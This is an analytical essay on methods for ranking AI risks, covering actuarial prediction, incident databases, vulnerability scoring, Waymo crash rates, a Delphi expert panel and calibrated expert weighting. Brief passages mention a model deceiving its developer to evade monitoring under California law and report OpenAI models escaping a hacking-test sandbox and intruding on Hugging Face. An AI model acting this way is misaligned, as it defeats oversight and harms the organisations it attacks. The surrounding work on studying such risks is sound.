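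The best-known exception is the rare, decisive fact. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, it would be absurd to follow the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. Such facts may still matter quite often, because there are many kinds of them.

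Experts too often think they have found a broken leg, a fact that justifies overriding the formula. When an expert and a formula give different yes-or-no answers, one of them is right, so experts who were right in most of these disagreements would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they usually aren't. Grove and Meehl say that the original example works because both the fact and its effect are certain, since anybody can see the cast and people in hip casts don't go out. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has "really changed" is not certain, and neither is its effect on the prisoner's behavior.

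This doesn't prove that deliberate overrides are usually wrong, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, because experts also disagree with formulas through inconsistency. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 cases right and an expert disagrees with it on 30. In five of those, the expert has spotted something like a broken leg and is right four times. The other 25 disagreements come from inconsistency, and the expert is right in nine. The expert's total is then 66, worse than the formula, even though the deliberate overrides were mostly right. Somebody who followed the formula except in those five cases would get 73. Grove and Meehl advise overriding rarely and only when the case is clear-cut, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians could do this.

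## Does the actuarial finding apply to AI incident records?

Formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians when both use the same facts. This suggests that, whatever evidence goes into a ranking of AI risks, combining it by a fixed rule should work better than combining it in one's head. The finding does not show that incident data will rank those risks better than experts do, because AI experts and incident databases start from different facts. An incident count is also only raw material for a formula until someone tests what it predicts.

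### Collecting data and combining it

Grove and Meehl explain that the meta-analysis of 136 studies excluded any comparison in which the clinician and the formula each had information the other lacked. A study could be included if the clinician had all the information the formula used and more. But if the clinician knew X and Y while the formula used Y and Z, the study was excluded, because the difference in accuracy could be due to either the information or the method.

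Experts and incident databases have different information. A security researcher may know about attacks that never became public, and may have a good idea of what next year's models will be able to do. The database holds hundreds of cases the researcher has never heard of. Comparing the two would mostly show which had the better information.

The meta-analysis also covered only health and human behavior, so studies of machine failures, including AI failures, could not have qualified.

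In *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished collecting data from combining it. Either step can rely on judgment or follow a fixed procedure.

| | A person combines the data | A fixed rule combines the data |
|---|---|---|
| Data from human judgment | A psychiatrist interviews a prisoner and predicts how parole will go | Wittman's scale adds up ratings of a patient |
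| Data from tests or records | A psychologist reads an MMPI profile and diagnoses the patient | Goldberg's rule adds and subtracts five MMPI scores |

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that fixed rules combined data better than expert judgment did, whether the data had been collected mechanically or through human judgment. The best results came from rules that used both kinds of data. This is mainly evidence about how to combine data, while the claim that incident data beat experts is about which kind of data to use.

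AI risk rankings mix judgment with fixed rules. Even a simple incident count depends on editors' judgment, and the Delphi panel of late 2025 used a fixed rule at the last step, averaging its members' ratings.

### A count is not yet a prediction rule

Burgess calculated his parole score by counting facts about each prisoner, then compared the scores with what happened on parole. An incident tally is also a count, but it counts the outcomes themselves, so it is less like an actuarial method than it looks. It becomes a prediction only with an added assumption, for example that next year's incidents will fall into the same categories in the same proportions.

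Two snapshots of the MIT AI Incident Tracker allow a rough test of that assumption. Based on the earlier snapshot, fraud should have made up about a fifth of the incidents added by the later one, behind capability failures. It made up more than half, so the earlier tally was wrong about even the largest category. The test isn't clean, since editors also add older events and the classifier may have changed some labels.

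To match what Goldberg's rule did, an incident-based ranking would need many similar cases, information about cases where nothing went wrong, a defined outcome to predict, a test on new cases, and roughly stable conditions.

An actuarial rule needs many similar cases. Fraud may have enough, but most categories of AI incident probably don't. The AI Incident Database has about 1,800 incidents, more than Goldberg's 861 patients. But every patient was scored on the same 11 measures, while the incidents include robot injuries, fake celebrity videos and invented legal citations. Sidhu and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody has settled where one incident ends and the next begins. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 500 people, that could be one incident or 500.

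The most damaging gap is that incident records leave out cases where nothing went wrong. Burgess had data on all 3,000 parolees, including those who stayed out of trouble. An incident corpus is like a file on only the parolees who broke the rules. Suppose 60% of the people in that file are under 25. Youth is linked to higher risk if 30% of all parolees are under 25, to neither higher nor lower risk if 60% are, and to lower risk if 80% are. We can't tell from the file alone which of these is true.

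Systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half of AI incidents, but this makes them unusually risky only if they account for much less than half of AI use. Incident records lack a measure of *exposure*, the amount of use over which incidents could occur, such as miles driven or queries answered. Data on near misses would also help. Mature high-risk industries collect it systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

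An actuarial rule needs a defined target. Goldberg's rule predicted whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic, but an AI ranking might predict the number of harmful events, the number that reach the news, or the total damage. Laws also differ in what they count as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Union's AI Act, under which a serious incident requires actual harm, with California's SB 53. The California law also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. Because of this difference, a formula fitted to European reports would not predict Californian ones.

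Tests on new cases are feasible but seem to be rare. Forecasting incidents is established practice in aviation, shipping and epidemiology. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI incident analysis is still at an early stage and has concentrated on causes and general patterns.

### Why old counts go stale

An actuarial method also depends on future cases resembling the ones used to build it. That assumption is fairly safe for groups of psychiatric patients a few years apart, but much less safe for AI systems.

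METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

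The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the horizons would still grow between about eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. Each horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

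Suppose breaking into a company's network takes a skilled person 20 hours. A model with a two-hour horizon will rarely succeed. A year later, a model with a 20-hour horizon might succeed about half the time, if the trend holds for hacking. Even a careful count of break-ins by models in the first year would be close to zero, and it would be a terrible guide to the second.

Counts can also overstate a risk, because incidents stay in the database even after a developer fixes the fault that caused them. The categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based scheme designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

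Multiplying every old count by the same factor wouldn't solve this, because AI abilities improve at different speeds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If harms follow the same pattern, old counts of cyberattacks will go out of date faster than those of bad advice.

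Using only recent incidents helps, but it leaves few cases. Among the incidents the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, two of Atherton's ten groups had only 12 each. A count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average from about 6 to 21, so much of the order among the smaller groups could be due to chance.

### Software flaws: a formula with outcomes to learn from

Unlike AI incident research, software security has a public list of things that could go wrong. Each publicly known software flaw gets an identifier, called a CVE, whether or not anyone ever exploits it. Security teams can't fix all of these flaws at once, so they need a ranking.

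The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that experts designed, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using features such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that somebody will exploit the flaw within 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes EPSS as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs, updated daily, from sources such as collections of attack code and dark-web monitoring.

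EPSS meets most of the requirements. It has a specific target and a very large number of cases, most of which are non-events. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) cites evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, or roughly 4% of the published total. Some of the apparent non-events may be attacks that nobody detected.

The developers can also measure how well the formula works. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* introduces the latest version, released on June 15, 2026, which scores more than 318,000 flaws. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1, Version 5 scored 0.633 and Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data from May 2026. Version 4 dates from March 2025, so its score reflects performance on new cases. The Version 5 score is equally good evidence only if the developers kept the May outcomes out of its training, and the announcement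 does not make clear whether they did.

CVSS is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Empirical Security points out that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or higher can mean fixing more than half of all published flaws. If attackers exploit only about 4% of flaws in a month, fewer than one in ten of those fixes could involve a flaw under attack that month. Jacobs compares CVSS with EPSS by how much work each requires to catch the same share of exploited flaws. By Empirical Security's account, EPSS requires much less work.

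The comparison between EPSS and CVSS mainly shows that a formula fitted to an outcome predicts that outcome better than a formula designed for something else. CVSS measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. The comparison doesn't show that data outperforms expert judgment, because CVSS is also a fixed rule and EPSS depends partly on expert work. The inputs to EPSS include entries from the US National Vulnerability Database, where analysts record CVSS ratings.

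An accurate probability of exploitation is also not enough to estimate expected harm, because a flaw can have a high EPSS score and still affect almost no organizations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of the flaws known to have been exploited turned up in no more than 0.02% of organizations, and that fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organizations.

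The main weakness is that software and attackers keep changing. EPSS accounts for this with daily updates and regular rebuilds, the last two versions being 15 months apart. A yearly ranking of AI risks based on all past incidents is neither updated daily nor regularly rebuilt.

### Driverless cars: known exposure and a human benchmark

Driverless cars have the best incident data of any AI system, largely because their mileage is recorded. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor ones. Waymo compares its NHTSA reports with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities.

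| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with a count as small as three.

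Without mileage, a count of incidents could suggest that driving risk is rising when it is falling. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

Even good data takes work to compare fairly. Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about a bump like that. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is, so the company concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

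Human drivers also leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. That correction favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Location matters more. The injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company that drove mostly in Phoenix would look safe compared with a single average for both cities. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the areas where its cars drive.

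TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that gives some support to Waymo's own figures. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The 68% difference is smaller than the one Waymo reports, though the two analyses cover different mileage and may not count the same kinds of crash.

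Waymo's crash data only partly meet the requirement of stable conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the rates may not hold on country roads. The total also combines miles driven by successive versions of the software. The crash rate is still unusually reliable for a risk ranking, but it can't show whether crashes matter more than fraud or data leaks, and estimates for those other risks have to come from other sources.

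### What does carry over?

The strongest lesson for AI risk rankings is that a fixed rule can be useful even when all its inputs come from experts. Wittman's scale beat the psychiatric staff even though it was built from the same sort of vague impressions they formed every day.

An AI risk panel could work in the same way. Instead of asking members how serious each risk is overall, the organizers could ask how likely an event is in the next year, how many people it would affect, and how much each person would lose. They would then multiply the three answers, in the same way for every risk. Here is an invented example:

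| Risk | Chance in a year | People affected | Loss per person | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10% | 1,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| E | 1% | 1 million | $200 | $2 million |

The rule puts E first, though somebody judging each risk as a whole might put D first because it is ten times as likely and harms each victim far more. Researchers can use incident counts to help fill in the first column wherever they know the exposure.

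The likely gain in accuracy is hard to predict. Without a good record of outcomes, the panel can't fit weights to the data and would have to use weights chosen in advance. Such weights did well on most of the tasks Dawes describes, but only because experts had picked factors that predicted the outcome. It is hard to check whether experts have done the same for AI risks that have rarely or never caused harm.

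Like averaging, a fixed rule does not correct errors the panelists share, so a panel that underestimates how many people fall for AI scams will still rank fraud too low. But the rule makes disagreements easier to locate. Two panelists who rank a risk very differently may find that they agree on its probability and differ only on the number of victims, which they can investigate.

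## When does the judgment of AI risk experts deserve trust?

Combining experts' estimates by a fixed rule helps only if the estimates are informative. Experts tend to judge well when they have often found out whether their earlier judgments were right. This feedback is common in security testing and rare in forecasts about society. Where it is missing, a panel can test its members on questions with known answers. The Delphi panel of late 2025 reported what its members believe about AI risks, which doesn't establish that they are right.

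### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career exposing bad intuitions, and Gary Klein, who studied good ones, set out to explore their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They treat intuition as a kind of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of earlier cases. This produces real skill only if the environment contains regular cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany particular outcomes, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

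Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise is already reflected in its price. Long-term political forecasters seem to have the same problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than to the specialists, arguing that large historical changes are too complex for anyone to predict.

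People can learn from cues that predict outcomes regularly but not with certainty. A good poker player, for example, loses many well-played hands but can still learn from the results, because good play wins over time.

Feedback can also mislead, as it did for Dawes's waiter. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease.

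People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, so a few flimsy facts that support the same conclusion can make somebody very sure. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He kept feeling that he understood each candidate, even after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

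Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under specific conditions.

### Testing a chatbot and predicting who will hold power

A security tester trying to make a chatbot reveal private data sees within seconds whether an attack worked, and can try again perhaps dozens of times a day. Similar attacks often succeed or fail for the same reasons. A tester's hunch that a new filter will miss a certain kind of message is therefore worth taking seriously, although the tester's skill may go out of date when the developer changes the model.

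Someone judging whether AI will centralize power by 2030 has few comparable cases to learn from and must wait years to learn the outcome. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened. This task looks much more like the political forecasting Tetlock studied than like nursing.

Judgment that fails Kahneman and Klein's conditions can still be useful, because the conditions apply to intuition and not to every kind of reasoning. An economist might argue from market shares, the cost of computing power and the history of earlier monopolies, and other people can check that argument step by step. Its value depends on the evidence and the logic, so the economist's years of experience add little by themselves.

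The same person can be an expert on one question and a beginner on the next. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well. Applying the two conditions to some questions about AI gives roughly these results:

| Question | Are there regular cues? | How good is the feedback? |
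|---|---|---|
| Will this attack get past this chatbot's filter? | Yes, until the model changes | Clear, within seconds |
| Is this bank payment part of an AI scam? | Often | Days or weeks, if the victim reports it |
| How many criminals will use this attack next year? | Some | Slow and incomplete |
| Will AI have centralized power by 2030? | Few known ones | Years away and open to dispute |

Security testers know which attacks work, but a risk ranking also depends on how many criminals will use those attacks and how much their victims will lose, and daily testing reveals little about either. A vote among testers could therefore be excellent evidence about which weaknesses are easiest to exploit but mediocre evidence about which cause the most harm.

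Experts on AI risk can also get feedback as misleading as the typhoid doctor's. Suppose an expert warns about an attack, the company adds a safeguard, and no attack follows. The warning may have prevented the attack, or there may never have been any danger. An expert who takes both an attack and its absence as proof of good judgment will grow more confident without getting better at judging risks.

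### How does a Delphi panel work?

A Delphi study gives experts feedback from each other, though it can't make real-world feedback arrive sooner. For the 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues required panelists to have either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The 272 panelists then decided for themselves which of the 24 risks were within their expertise.

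In the first round, in September 2025, panelists rated each of those risks by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points stood for the probability that harm over the next five years would reach each level. Panelists did this for both scenarios, business as usual and cost-effective safeguards, and could explain their reasons in writing.

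In October they saw charts of the group's answers, the other panelists' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries. The panelists could then change their answers. They repeated the process in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds.

Anonymity makes it harder for famous or forceful members to sway the rest. Reading other people's reasons can also clear up disagreements caused by misunderstanding a definition.

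Panelists could express uncertainty by dividing points among severity levels. One panelist gave "substantial" harm from discrimination 70 points and "severe" harm 30. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, that answer has a mean severity of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3 and assigns zero probability to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues averaged answers like this one to get the panel's figures.

Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the collapse of infrastructure across several countries or of democracy worldwide also counted as a catastrophe. These are the results under business as usual for the five risks with the highest mean severity:

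| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Ranking the risks by the chance of catastrophe would change the top five. The panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governance failure about 14%. Both would rank above false information, which would drop to seventh at best.

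Mean severity also differs from expected harm because it treats the levels as evenly spaced, although each step from "substantial" upward multiplies the financial loss at least a hundredfold. Suppose one risk is certain to cause severe harm, while another has an even chance of causing substantial or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 4, but the first would cost at most $10 billion and the second at least $50 billion on average.

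### How much can the panel's numbers bear?

Saeri and colleagues say that the panel's probabilities summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". If the panel were well calibrated, about a fifth of the risks it rates at 20% would lead to catastrophe. Nobody can check this yet, and even in 2030 there will be only 24 outcomes to check.

The intervals in the table show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure accuracy. If all 120 specialists in dangerous capabilities had answered 20%, the interval would have had no width, even if the true figure were far from 20%.

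The order of the risks is uncertain even as a summary of opinion. All five intervals include 17.5%. The difference between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably not due to chance, but the differences between neighboring risks could be.

The definition of catastrophe adds uncertainty because panelists may have had different events in mind. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss qualifies, which treats one death as equivalent to $100,000. One panelist's 20% could mostly reflect the chance of financial loss, and another's the chance of mass deaths. A $50 billion loss fits no level, since "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

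**The severity ratings are not a consensus.** Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity, because they considered one unsuitable for answers spread over several levels. They did set one for their questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. For those, at least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median, and most had to be exactly on it (over 60% according to the main text, over 50% according to the supplement).

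They also report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. An average can hide such disagreement. If half a panel says 0% and the other half says 40%, the average is 20%, which nobody on the panel believes. Something like this may have happened with the estimates for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because some panelists thought the risk implausible with current designs, while others thought it could quickly become catastrophic.

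**The panel may not represent AI experts in general.** The team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of the people invited this way (20%) completed the survey. The other panelists, about 109, came through a public self-nomination form or other outreach. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

The effect could be large. If the fifth who responded estimate a 20% chance, on average, that a risk leads to catastrophe, and the rest would have said 10%, the average for everyone invited would be 12%.

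**Panelists judged their own expertise.** On average they claimed it in more than eight of the 24 risks. Some AI researchers do work across many areas, but Kahneman and Klein warn that people who lack real skill in a task usually don't know it.

Self-selection could distort the ranking as well as the probabilities, because a different group rated each risk. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If security specialists exaggerate more than environmental specialists do, cyberattacks will rank too high. The order would still be right if every panelist doubled the true chance of catastrophe.

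Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth among top concerns. Differences in who answered may also help explain this gap, since 111 panelists rated its severity, while all 272 could pick it as a concern.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasts because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They accept that this may have made the probabilities less accurate, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The choice makes more sense for ranking the risks than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is, because a forecaster who can't distinguish "dangerous capabilities" from "weapons and cyberattacks" can't sensibly rank one above the other.

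### Testing the experts

Experts may agree only because they share the same mistakes, especially in the last round of a Delphi study, when the panelists have read each other's answers. Measuring their accuracy requires questions with known answers.

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed the *classical model*, which uses such questions to set how much weight each expert gets. Researchers have since applied it to nuclear safety, volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

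Experts answer two sets of questions. The *target questions* are the ones the organizers care about, such as how much money AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost by 2030. The *calibration questions* come from the same field, but the experts don't know the answers, while the organizers already know them or will soon learn them. For every question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true answer.

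One calibration question in a food safety study asked experts how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The experts weren't expected to know the answer, which was 200, but someone who understands food safety should be able to give a sensible range.

Each expert then gets two scores. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten questions, such an expert's ranges should miss the truth about once. Three or more misses have a probability of 0.07, four or more 0.01, and five or more 0.002. (This is a simplified version. The full score also checks how often the truth is above or below the middle estimate, and it penalizes ranges that are too wide as well as too narrow.)

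The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who says a hazard has affected between 5% and 10% of a population is more useful than one who says between 3% and 90%, if both are equally well calibrated.

Multiplying the two scores gives each expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight at all. Here is an invented example with three experts and a cutoff of 0.01:

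| | Expert F | Expert G | Expert H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses out of ten | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| Final weight | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that cyberattack losses exceed $100 billion | 2% | 10% | 40% |

The panel's estimate would be about 17% with equal weights, but it is about 3.4% with the classical model's weights (0.82 × 2% + 0.18 × 10%). Expert H gave the narrowest ranges, but that couldn't make up for missing half the answers. In real studies, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands.

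The combined figure falls here only because the least accurate expert is also the most worried. The method doesn't favor low estimates, and if Experts F and H swapped their answers to the target question, the figure would rise to about 35%.

### Does weighting experts by their scores work?

Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

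Bad luck or a tiring day could explain those differences in accuracy between experts. To check, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, a panel's real average accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are consistently better than others, at least on calibration questions.

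It is harder to show that the weights improve new predictions, because organizers rarely learn the answers to their target questions. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. With ten questions, they can use eight to set the weights and two to test them, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49.

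Those wins are on accuracy and information combined, and they come from information, because the weighted panels gave considerably narrower ranges. They were slightly less accurate on the hidden questions, with an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. Weighting is therefore a good choice for somebody who needs a precise estimate, but less clearly so for somebody whose main worry is overconfidence.

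Combining experts' full ranges instead of averaging their middle estimates may deliver most of the benefit with less effort. In the ground beef example, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, far above the true answer of 200. When the analysts combined the experts' full ranges into one probability distribution and took its midpoint, they got close to 200, even though they weighted every expert equally.

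Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore improved the error ratio by only about 13% over equal weights. Even that may overstate their benefit, since the weights seem to come from the same questions used in the comparison.

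Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen hid one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that hiding one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, which makes the panel's estimate 50%. Hiding one of the tails makes the first expert look better, so the panel's estimate for heads rises to 68%, leaving only a 32% chance for the hidden tail. Hiding a head has the reverse effect, so the panel does worse than it should every time.

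That answers part of the criticism, but the method still fails in some cases. In a San Diego study, the weighted panel did worse than an equally weighted one no matter how many questions the researchers hid. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, also says that a test of ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. Cooke co-wrote both large studies that favor the method, so more tests by independent teams would be valuable.

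All this evidence comes from calibration questions, which is its most serious limitation for AI risk. It suggests that experts who do well on some questions will do well on similar ones, but it can't show that they will do well on target questions of a very different kind.

### Could an AI risk panel use the classical model?

Saeri and colleagues don't mention any calibration questions. Cooke's 2022 list of selected publications includes a 2012 study of information security risks, which is a fairly close subject, but no panel on AI risk. The list is selective and more than four years old, so somebody may have tried such a panel.

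Good calibration questions exist for at least some AI risks. Organizers could ask how many fraud cases the AI Incident Database added last quarter, how many software flaws attackers exploited last month, or how often a new model succeeded on an unpublished hacking test. Panelists would give ranges, which the organizers could score within weeks.

The effort required is a bigger obstacle. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised meetings and advise against mailing questionnaires to large groups. With ten calibration questions for each risk, the average member of the 2026 panel would have had to answer more than 80 extra questions, in addition to rating severity, vulnerability and responsibility. A smaller panel rating fewer risks would be more practical.

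The method is also least convincing on the questions where a check on the experts would be most useful. An expert who accurately estimates next month's scams will probably make better estimates of next year's, but may have no special ability to predict whether AI will centralize power. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behavior. On such questions, a high calibration score would mainly show that an expert can express uncertainty well, not that they know much about the outcome. That skill could still help a panel avoid overconfident estimates.

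## What do AI incident records leave out?

Some kinds of harm are far more likely than others to reach an incident database. Celebrity deepfake scams make easy news stories, for example, while job applicants rejected by a biased algorithm seldom learn that it was biased. Ranking AI risks by recorded incidents can therefore put them in the wrong order, even if every entry is accurate. New laws that require companies to report incidents will fill some of the gaps, but mostly for rare and severe events.

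### How unequal reporting reverses a ranking

An event counts toward a ranking only after somebody notices the harm, somebody traces it to an AI system, somebody makes it public, a journalist covers it, an editor enters it in a database, and a person or a language model files it under the right risk. The chance that an event completes all these steps is its *reporting probability*.

Suppose that in one year AI systems play a part in 1,000 scams and 5,000 unfair job rejections. In this invented example, the table shows how many are left after each step:

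| Step | Scams | Unfair rejections |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Somebody notices the harm | 800 | 500 |
| Somebody traces it to AI | 400 | 100 |
| Somebody makes it public | 200 | 50 |
| The press covers it | 100 | 20 |
| An editor enters it | 50 | 10 |
| It gets the right label | 50 | 10 |

Scams have a 5% chance of being reported, and rejections have a 0.2% chance. The database therefore contains five times as many scams as rejections, even though rejections are five times as common.

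The database reverses the order of the two harms because a scam is 25 times as likely as a rejection to be recorded, while rejections are only five times as common. Low reporting alone wouldn't cause this error. If both harms had a reporting probability of 0.2%, the database would have two scams and ten rejections, which is the right order.

Most of the cases missing from the record in the example are lost before any journalist or editor gets involved. Once somebody has traced the harm to AI, 40% of the scams remain but only 2% of the rejections. Better editing would recover almost none of the other 98% of rejections.

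### Does anybody notice the harm and trace it to AI?

Even companies that monitor their AI services automatically depend heavily on people to notice problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models, from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services, while automated monitors caught the rest. The monitors also had a higher rate of false alarms for generative AI services (11.0%) than for the other services (3.8%).

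Part of the difference may be temporary. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. But a monitor built to detect crashes and slow responses can't easily detect a fluent wrong answer, and users were often the ones who reported bad answers.

Most of these incidents were faults such as slow service or failed deployments, not injuries or losses to the public, so the 38.3% figure doesn't apply to the AI Incident Database. The figure also covers only detected incidents. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and neither the user nor the monitor notices, the study doesn't count the error, so the share of problems that monitors miss is probably higher than 38.3%.

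People can notice a harm without being able to trace it to a particular AI system. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, detected and stopped an intrusion that looked like the work of an AI agent. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. A hospital or a small business, without Hugging Face's expertise in AI, might well have recorded the intrusion as an ordinary cyberattack.

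When neither the developer nor the user of an AI system can be identified, few harms other than deepfakes seem to reach the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 incidents from the database. Both the developer and the user were unknown in only 9.4% of them, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. Deepfakes are an exception because people can often recognize one without knowing who made it.

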